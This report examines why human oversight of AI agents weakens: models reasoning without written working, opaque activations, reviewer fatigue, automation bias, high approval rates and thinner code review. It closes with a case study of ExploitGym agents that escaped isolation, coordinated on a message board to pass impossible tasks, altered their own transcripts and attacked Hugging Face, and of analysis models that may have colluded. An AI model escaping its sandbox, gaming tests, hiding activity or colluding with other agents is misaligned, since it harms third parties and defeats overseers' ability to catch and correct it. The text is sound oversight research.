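The strongest models can now do much more reasoning without writing it down. In December 2026, AISI published results from its testing of models before release, in the study by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that found monitorability weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures. The researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any working, and expressed difficulty as the time a strong student in mathematics competitions would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models tested before it.

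Both figures are estimates of difficulty, not of the time the model took. They also don't translate directly into a number of reasoning steps, because a student may spend much of the 40 minutes on false starts, while a model may remember a useful theorem or try several approaches at once. Competition problems are unlike most agent work, in which the agent has to open files, run commands and wait for results, all of which leave entries in the transcript. The test measured what models can do without written working, not how often they leave it out when they are free to write.

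Even so, the increase is much larger than earlier measurements suggested. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could solve 3.5-minute problems half the time without written reasoning, and that this length had been doubling every nine months. At that pace, reaching 40 minutes would have taken more than two and a half years, but Astra appeared about nine months later. Some of the difference may come from the tests. Greenblatt had found that scores rose substantially when the prompt repeated the problem.

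OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives a reason to expect models to get even better at reasoning without written steps. It found that this ability improves when initial training makes a model better at predicting text, which is also what developers aim for when they build larger models. Some changes to a model's design also improve it. OpenAI calls this ability an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but concludes that written chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

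Giving reviewers less to read does not make oversight easier. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor than short ones, and that monitors that read chains of thought outperform those that see only actions. If the retailer's agent had written two pages on its choice of 0.62, the transcript would have taken longer to read, but the employee might have understood it.

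### Numbers with no plain reading

A model's unwritten reasoning still leaves a trace in its activations. Engineers can record these, but the result is something like Weinberg's tape. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each layer passes on 8,000 numbers per token. A transcript of 3,000 tokens, which a person could read in about ten minutes, would correspond to 1.44 billion numbers. Most of these have no meaning on their own, because a model usually represents one concept through many numbers and uses the same number for many concepts. This is a pure case of Burrell's third kind of opacity, since nobody is hiding anything and no amount of ordinary technical training would enable a person to read the numbers directly.

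Unreadable material could become a larger share of the record. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) also counts memory that people cannot read toward a model's opaque serial depth, which is how much step-by-step reasoning the model can do without writing it as readable text. A model that stored its notes from January as numbers and used them in June could carry out a long piece of reasoning without writing any of it as text. The paper acknowledges that some harmful actions need little such reasoning, so a model with low depth is not automatically safe. It claims that when a task requires a long sequence of dependent steps, a model with low depth has to write some of them down.

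### What opacity costs in reviewing time

For records that people can eventually understand, opacity adds to the time that each one takes. If a team has *H* hours, reading a record takes *r* hours and recovering its context takes another *c*, then:

records understood = *H* / (*r* + *c*)

The retailer's team can read 240 transcripts a week at ten minutes each, but it can understand them all at that pace only if they make sense without other sources. If each one also requires 30 minutes of looking up old files and asking colleagues, the team can understand 60 a week, or about 0.17% of the week's total. A sample of 300, enough for a 95% chance of including a fault that affects one run in a hundred, would then take the team five weeks instead of a little over one.

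The formula also shows which improvement would help most. Halving reading time would raise the weekly total only from 60 to about 69, while halving the time needed to recover context would raise it to 96. A company that buys software to summarise transcripts may therefore be disappointed if its reviewers spend most of their time finding out what the entries refer to.

Recovering context often takes less time per record when several records share it. If ten transcripts come from the same job, the team needs 100 minutes to read them and 30 to learn the background, so it can understand about 185 a week. But transcripts from one job also tend to share the same faults, so the team learns less from them about the rest of the retailer's work. A purely random sample is more representative but takes longer to understand, because almost every transcript in it comes from a job that the reviewer has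 to learn from the beginning.

Delay makes *c* larger. On the day of a run, the team might get the context it needs in five minutes by asking the right colleague, and at that rate it could understand 160 transcripts a week. Three months later, the colleague may have left and the files may have changed. Recovering the context could then take an hour, and the weekly total would fall to 34. A backlog makes records more opaque, and the extra time they need makes the backlog grow faster. If a record is essentially opaque, no value of *c* is large enough to make it understandable.

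### When showing more makes errors harder to catch

An obvious response is to show reviewers more of how a system works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with 3,800 people that tested whether this helps. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple model, which multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and added up the results.

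In the first experiment, researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups saw a model that used either two features or eight, with its formula either visible or hidden, and the fifth had no model. After practicing on ten apartments with their true prices, participants estimated the prices of twelve more. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models gave almost identical predictions for the final twelve, so any difference between the four groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

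The last two apartments were chosen to expose the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom without accounting for how few bedrooms there were, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula, including the $350,000 figure, still stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not (*p* = 0.003, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in a thousand). The other apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the formula estimated its sale price less accurately than those who used the model without seeing the formula, and people with no model were the most accurate.

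People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. They understood the model better in that sense, but were no better at judging when to rely on it. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices reduced to a tenth, gave nearly the same results.

The later experiments suggest that the extra detail in the formula may have drawn attention away from the apartment's odd combination of rooms. In the third, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's errors better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

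The participants were members of the public recruited online for a few dollars, and experts who review the same system every day might do better. The price formula was also far simpler than an agent's transcript. But because it was short enough for anyone to understand, the experiments show that added detail can do harm even when the material is easy to understand. If the retailer attached all the forecast's settings to the entry about 0.62, the employee could more easily overlook the one fact that mattered, perhaps that the sales history now covered a single year. A one-line note about the shorter history would probably be more useful.

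### Whether interpretability tools can lower the cost

Better methods could reduce each of these difficulties. Humphreys accepts that opacity can disappear when methods improve, for example if mathematicians find an exact solution to equations that scientists could previously only simulate. Interpretability research aims to make AI models less opaque by translating their internal numbers into terms that people understand. If an interpretability tool could show that the shortened sales history had led the agent to 0.62, it might cut the time needed to recover the context of each transcript from 30 minutes to five. The retailer's team would then understand 160 transcripts a week instead of 60.

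Some tools already have practical uses. A probe is a small program trained to detect one particular thing in a model's activations, such as whether the model is treating a request as dangerous. In May 2026, Taylor and colleagues reported that simple probes were entering production. In Taylor's personal view, when researchers deliberately build a model with a hidden goal that it is aware of, investigators can usually find the goal, in part by looking inside the model. But in such tests, investigators already suspect that the model is hiding something. A probe for a known danger would not have helped the employee understand why 0.62 was better than 0.70, because nobody would have thought to train one for that question.

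More ambitious methods try to trace how a model reached a particular answer. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic described how its Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Tracing thus revealed an explanation that was missing from the written record. But researchers needed a few hours to understand the steps behind a prompt of only a few dozen words. At that rate, a team with 40 hours a week could explain perhaps a dozen short answers in a week, but could not get through a single full transcript.

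Faster tools may reduce those hours, but models may also become harder to interpret. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* predicts this for models that do a lot of unwritten reasoning, because they are likely to follow several lines of thought at once or use concepts that people don't have. When GPT-6 Astra appeared, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak wrote that monitoring the chain of thought has "no good substitute now", The Stack reported. Interpretability tools could therefore improve considerably and still explain a smaller share of what the newest models do.

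Organisations can keep the option of explaining old decisions with later tools, provided someone saves the model and the exact text it processed. Anyone with both can recalculate the activations almost exactly, so organisations don't have to store 1.44 billion numbers for every transcript. A retailer that rents its agents from an AI company usually has no copy of the model, and once the company deletes that version, nobody can recalculate the activations from the transcript.

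## What heavy volume does to human reviewers

The retailer's team may have time to read 240 transcripts a week, but it won't read the last one as carefully as the first. Reviewers get tired, come to expect harmless records, and rely on whatever warning or summary the software gives them. Over months, they may also forget how to do the work they are checking. A reviewer can then open and approve every transcript while examining almost nothing in them.

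### The irony of automation

Psychologists described this problem long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants and aircraft where automatic systems had taken over most of the control. Designers saw human operators as unreliable and tried to remove them, but left them the tasks nobody knew how to automate. Operators mainly had to watch that the automatic system was working and take over when it wasn't.

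Automation makes it harder for operators to take over from a system and to check its decisions. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who only watches doesn't get that feel, yet has to take over when something has gone wrong and running the plant takes more skill than usual. Companies install automatic systems because the systems make decisions better or faster than operators, then ask the operators to confirm that those decisions are correct. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

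*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, extends the argument to AI agents and summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to catch an agent's mistakes while trying to finish a task. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can study them, so users fall back on quick, habitual judgement, and people don't easily switch from that to careful analysis mid-task. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have kept their knowledge fresh, so a month later they are slightly worse at judging its output and rely on it a little more.

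The decline could also affect the agents themselves. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems, and a tired user tends to approve a confident plan that is easy to skim. If training counts that approval as a success, the next version will produce more such plans, and users will look at them even less closely. This can happen without any developer intending it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it. Much of their evidence comes from older forms of automation or from people's accounts of their own work.

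### Falling vigilance

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, but after a long period without trouble, operators are unlikely to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

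Reading transcripts is more active than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly. But reviewers looking for rare faults also go long stretches without finding one. If one alarm in a thousand is real and each takes five minutes to check, a reviewer spends about 83 hours on false alarms for every real one.

Automatic systems can also make a growing problem hard to notice. Bainbridge noted that a controller may keep compensating for a fault, so that no trend appears until the fault is beyond control. An agent can do the same without concealing anything. Suppose a supplier's website responds more slowly each week, and the retailer's agent retries until it gets an answer. Every transcript ends in success until retrying no longer works.

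### Automation bias

Automated help can reduce people's attention even when they have plenty to do. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. People and organisations may favour the system's output even when other information contradicts it.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured the effect in 80 students who each completed eight short simulated flights. The students kept a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid sometimes failed but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

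Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the instruments. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

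The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. An organisation that cares only about the average would be right to use it. But human overseers are there largely to catch what the automatic system misses, and the aid made people worse at those cases. If the retailer's monitor highlights suspicious transcripts, reviewers will probably find more faults in total, but they may stop looking carefully at the unmarked ones.

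Software developers take similar shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) documents the rules of thumb they use to manage the trade-offs of overseeing agents. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both assumptions save time and are often right. But they wouldn't have helped the retailer notice that an agent had switched off the check for duplicate orders if the plan didn't mention the check and nobody had written a test for it.

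### Repeated approval requests

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. Neither figure proves inattention, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

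The later announcement describes a more direct test of attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on code in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

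Fatigue explains the drop in refusals from 17% to 5%, but it can't be the main reason that most testers approved the command, because about five in six approved it even early in a session. Some had probably learned the habit of approving requests before the study began, and people might take more care with their own code than with a stranger's. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the gap between the testers and the check is very large. Adding the testers' refusals to the automated check would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

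A permission request may also tell the user too little to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

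Many users avoid permission requests by approving actions in advance. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

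The same study gives some support to a more favourable explanation. Experienced users interrupted the agent at about 9% of steps, compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic reads as a shift from approving every command to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That may well be the better strategy. But the interruption rate doesn't show whether users stop the agent at the steps that matter, and they can't interrupt a run they aren't watching.

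Approvals are also a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If an employee approves 200 changes to supplier settings without reading them, a tool that uses past decisions to set future permissions could treat those approvals as a sign that the employee no longer wants to see such changes.

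### Losing the skill to judge

Even attentive reviewers need to know the work they review. Bainbridge pointed out that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and develop it only by acting and seeing the results. In 1983 the people monitoring automated plants had often run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported concern that the plants depended on skills later operators would never acquire. Automation can therefore weaken oversight by letting experts forget what they know and by giving beginners too little practice.

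In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how using AI affects people learning something new. Their 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who had used the programming language Python every week for at least a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned half to work with an AI assistant and half without one. Everyone completed two coding tasks with Trio and then took a quiz on it.

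The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one in a hundred such experiments (*p* = 0.01). The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the ability to work out why code fails. The AI group's median time was 19.5 minutes and the other group's was 23, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

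How participants used the assistant seems to have affected their scores. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these styles, so the more capable participants may have preferred to ask questions. The experiment was also small and short. It measured how well people learned a new skill, not whether experts lose one they already have, so it is stronger evidence about future reviewers than about current ones.

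Some people expect these effects to fade as users adapt, as they did with search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that people evaluate what a search engine returns, whereas an agent takes actions and people have to follow its plan while it runs. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as new capabilities arrive. The example of the participants who asked conceptual questions suggests that adaptation is possible, but it may require people to keep doing work that the agent could do for them, and a team with a growing backlog has little time for that.

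### Code review at AI companies

Software companies have long relied on engineers to read each other's changes before merging them into the shared code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this is changing at the company, which uses its own agents heavily. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code's first release in February 2025. One employee had not written any code for about five months.

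Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer since 2024 "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output as without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. This matters less for reviewers' workload, because code that adds little value takes as long to read as the same amount of useful code.

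Human review had already become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can be merged. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service before they reached users. That is a substantial gain, because very capable engineers had missed those bugs, but about two thirds of them would still have got through. A test on past code also can't show whether engineers read less carefully once they know a machine has checked the code first, as Skitka's students did with their instruments.

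Anthropic also reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less over the past year, and treats this as evidence that Claude's code works. Better models probably explain much of the change, since Claude also improved greatly on independent tests. But corrections would also fall if staff examined the work less closely. Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge whether a session succeeded, and a session counts as a success only if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. An error that neither the engineer nor the judging model noticed would not stop a session from counting as a success.

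Some employees at AI companies have described a loss of understanding. One at Anthropic wrote of days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues quote the pseudonymous OpenAI researcher roon, who wrote that staff had no real choice but to have another copy of the model read its output. The change was recent, as "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". Daniel Selsam, also at OpenAI, said colleagues depended on the models "even to perceive the world".

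These are a few individuals' impressions, and staff who feel uneasy may be more likely to write about it. But Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, has described plans for something similar. He says Anthropic is moving towards a stage where hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, most of them started by Claude, and people monitor them "by exception".

### Review comments in open-source AI projects

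AI companies publish little about how closely their staff read code, so Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that do notable AI work. They compared pull requests from the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with those from October 2025 to June 2026. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that other developers can review before someone merges it.

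The researchers measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a merged pull request, and how many comments human reviewers left on specific lines of code. To keep periods comparable, they counted only activity within eight weeks of each pull request being opened. They identified AI-written code from traces such as a coding agent's name in the change record. By this method, AI had contributed to about 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026, but the real share is certainly higher because many tools leave no trace.

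Human review looks healthy if judged only by the share of pull requests that receive a formal review. For pull requests without detected AI, that share hardly changed, from about 78% in early 2024 to 79% in June 2026. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with detected AI, but the gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors.

Comments fell much more. Dividing the published monthly totals by the number of reviewed pull requests separates the effect of fewer comments from that of larger changes:

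| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no detected AI | June 2026, detected AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Reviewers left slightly fewer comments on each pull request, but the main change is that pull requests became much longer. If they had stayed at 366 lines, 1.10 comments each would have come to about 3 per thousand lines instead of 1.82. In June 2026, reviewers left almost the same number of comments on changes with and without signs of AI, although those with signs of AI were more than a quarter longer.

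Reviewers in the study did more reviewing overall but covered each line of code less thoroughly. They wrote about twice as many comments a month in June 2026 as in early 2024, while the amount of reviewed code grew nearly fivefold. Part of this growth came from projects that were new or had been too inactive to count in 2024, but comments per line fell by about as much in the 332 repositories that were active throughout.

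Human review became rarest for the accounts that produced the most changes. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that had used automation to merge at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout, the share reviewed in June 2026 was 44%, so much of the drop came from projects that joined the data later. The classification depends only on volume, and some of these accounts may run simple scripts that need little review.

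A comment is only a rough sign of attention. A reviewer who understands a good change may have nothing to add, and automated reviewers may now catch the small mistakes that people used to point out. The line counts include software-generated files that nobody needs to read. Public projects also differ from the internal work of AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues accept that such measures can't show whether anyone understood the code, which is partly why they propose auditing understanding directly. Still, steady review rates and thinner comments are what one would expect if reviewers kept approving changes but examined them less closely.

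### Twenty-second approvals of military targets

*Signals in the Noise* describes officers who approved AI-suggested targets in as little as twenty seconds, which shows that high stakes don't guarantee that reviewers will examine what they approve. At an average reading speed, a person can read about 80 words in that time. An officer working at that pace could approve 180 targets an hour.

The officers checked a demographic characteristic, but that couldn't show whether the system had classified the person correctly, because someone wrongly identified as a combatant could easily have the expected characteristic. Developers make a similar mistake when they take a passed test as proof that the code does what they wanted. A quick check of one property can also make approval feel justified.

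Commanders can set a pace that leaves no time for examination, and officers may believe they are allowed to rely on the system. These causes may matter more here than fatigue, in which case rest breaks or concentration training would change very little. At 180 decisions an hour, even a fully alert officer has only twenty seconds for each.

### Whether accountability restores attention

People might check more carefully if they expected to answer for the result. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues tested this in two groups of participants in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996) and found less automation bias among those who saw themselves as accountable. Bodkin and colleagues cite another 1996 experiment, by Kathleen Mosier and coauthors, as evidence that people who feel accountable for their decisions make more effort to verify them, and they expect comprehension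 audits to have this effect on research staff.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues got a less encouraging result with pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays. The pilots flew scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, but this finding came from an analysis after the experiment. Conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more, in which case a manager could not produce the same behaviour by announcing a new rule.

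In another of Skitka's experiments, adding a second person didn't help either. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs as pilot and co-pilot. Some learned that they must verify the automated aid's output, and others also learned about the errors people tend to make with such aids. Half saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. Having a partner, receiving the training or seeing the prompt did not significantly reduce this number.

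These experiments suggest that accountability works when people take it seriously and have the means to act on it. What they are accountable for also matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that reviewers not benefit from the work they approve, and that organisations drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. If the retailer counts closed cases every Friday but traces missed faults to their reviewers only once a year, the weekly count will probably influence reviewers more.

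### Whether better interfaces restore attention

Software can interrupt people less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a sandbox, a closed area in which an agent can act without asking, cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. In Anthropic's experiment, however, even testers who had seen few requests refused only about 17% of dangerous commands. Fewer requests save time and reduce fatigue, but the remaining ones also have to be easier to judge.

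People seem to engage more with some kinds of request than others. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the work at a level where users know what they want, so many rejections may reflect a preference for another approach. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how well users spot danger. A good plan doesn't guarantee good actions either. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. The retailer's employee might sensibly approve a plan to speed up order processing and never learn that the agent later switched off the duplicate check to do it.

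Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest another approach, in which users record their own view before they see the agent's answer. The apartment-price experiments support this, since people who made their own estimates first were better at correcting the model's errors. But a reviewer who has to work out a sensible forecast setting before seeing the agent's 0.62 must do much of the agent's job, so the retailer's reviewers could have time for this only on a few important decisions.

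Organisations can also watch for signs that reviewers' attention is failing. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or if complex changes take no longer to approve than simple ones, reviewers may have stopped examining the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. A reviewer who knows that the company times each approval can leave the transcript open while doing something else.

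Breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI depend less on a tired person's judgement. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. These measures take time away from review. If the retailer's team spent four of its 40 weekly hours doing the agents' work by hand, it could read 216 transcripts instead of 240. That would be worthwhile if it raised the share of faults that reviewers recognise by more than about a ninth, for example from 50% to 56%.

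Users may resist these measures even when they work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, and users can usually choose a rival product that interrupts them less. So companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to remove the pauses in which a user might notice a mistake.

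## A test case: investigating the 2026 Hugging Face attack

Unlike routine reviewers, people who investigate a serious incident know that something went wrong and roughly when, and they have good reason to pay attention. After the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, outside investigators also had wide access to records of what the agents had done and written, but they could read only a tiny part of those records themselves.

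In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 of them began communicating on an improvised message board. Many had impossible tasks, and they looked together for ways to get a passing score anyway. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, and between 11 and 13 July agents ran commands on its servers and copied private data. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until about a week after the breach. OpenAI disclosed its agents'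 role on 21 July.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's technical report gives the details. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff who investigated found that ExploitGym agents were passing messages through a shared software service, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

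The service failed on 4 July under the volume of agent activity, and responders discovered that someone had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July. At that point, the incident response leaders still did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

Most of the five steps from an event to a correction had therefore succeeded by 27 June. A tool had selected the right activity. People had examined it and roughly understood what the agents were doing, but they did not think it was serious enough to act on.

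OpenAI was also monitoring chains of thought at the time, but mainly those of agents its staff used for coding. It has since extended this monitoring to tests and training, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since one agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the other agents. But OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident, so the incident is an easy test of it.

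### A hundred years of reading

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between late July and mid-August. They received about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most of the entries were fragments of files, and after the investigators pieced these together, the board contained just over 70,000 messages and files.

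Wijk and colleagues describe most of the transcripts as very long, often many millions of tokens, but OpenAI removed some exact figures from the published report. If the average was three million tokens, the transcripts would total 3.9 billion tokens. At about 52 hours per million tokens, one person would need a little over 200,000 hours to read them, or about 100 working years of 2,000 hours each. Reading them would take about 34 years if the average was one million tokens, or 340 if it was ten million.

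If all three investigators had read ten hours a day on all six days, they would have read for a total of 180 hours. At three million tokens per transcript, that is enough time to finish one and start a second.

OpenAI gave them free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model instead, and they used about $400,000 worth of it. Paying people $50 an hour to read every transcript once would have cost about $10 million. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting the team process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, 3.9 billion tokens would take about ten minutes.

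### Finding out which transcripts were missing

The investigators first had to check whether they had the right transcripts. For the first two visits they worked with about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the second visit, they drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages related to the attack and estimated that the selected transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

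This estimate was possible only because the message board was a second record of the same events. Reading those 285 transcripts, however carefully, would not have produced it.

OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. It chose them by a simpler rule, selecting agents that had used the main message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, an analysis agent found the exact action that had written 93, identified only a likely author for six, and could not trace the last one.

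This works much like the elusion test in legal discovery. One failure in a hundred is compatible with up to 5% of messages coming from agents outside the set. The result is good evidence that the team had transcripts of most of the activity, but a few important messages could still have come from agents whose transcripts were missing.

The transcripts also had gaps, partly because some agents' computing environments had restarted and lost recent entries. The investigators think they had records of a little over 90% of what agents did on the board during the week of the attack. Some agents had altered small parts of their own transcripts, and the investigators could not rule out other changes they had missed.

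### Errors that came from scale

Because of the volume, AI agents did most of the reading. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and often managed several layers of sub-agents. The investigators chose twelve kinds of behaviour to look for, such as joining the attack, helping other agents or trying to warn people. For each, the model went through every transcript, picked out relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of others, and wrote up its conclusions.

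The investigators checked this work by reading many of the messages and selected parts of transcripts. Analysis agents had picked most of these parts, though the investigators chose some at random. Checking a passage that an agent picked can show whether the agent misread it, but not whether the agent overlooked a more important one.

The agents' analysis was also too long to check fully. They wrote well over a thousand pages, which would take about 35 hours to read once at 500 words a page. Much of the writing was hard to understand, and the agents often failed to highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators had no time to read and use much of what the agents had written.

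Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect that they missed other errors.

The team could check some of the agents' work against known answers. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so an analysis agent helped estimate the times from points in the transcripts where an agent had looked up the time or received it from a website. To test the method, the team hid the known times one by one and estimated each from the rest. Half of the roughly 139,000 estimates were within 12 seconds of the known time, but the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions for comparison. There are no known answers for checking whether a summary describes an agent's behaviour fairly.

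The summaries were often too favourable to the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository. The analysis agent that described this did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

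GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents ran on it, and the rest ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Wijk and colleagues did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they wrote that they could not rule out that it "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture", and were not confident they would have caught it. They also worried that reading so many transcripts of agents working together might have made the model more likely to collude with those agents.

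A model from another developer might have made different mistakes, but OpenAI would have had to let it process confidential transcripts. To check the work completely, people would have had to read everything the model had read, which would have taken a hundred years.

### Errors that came from opacity

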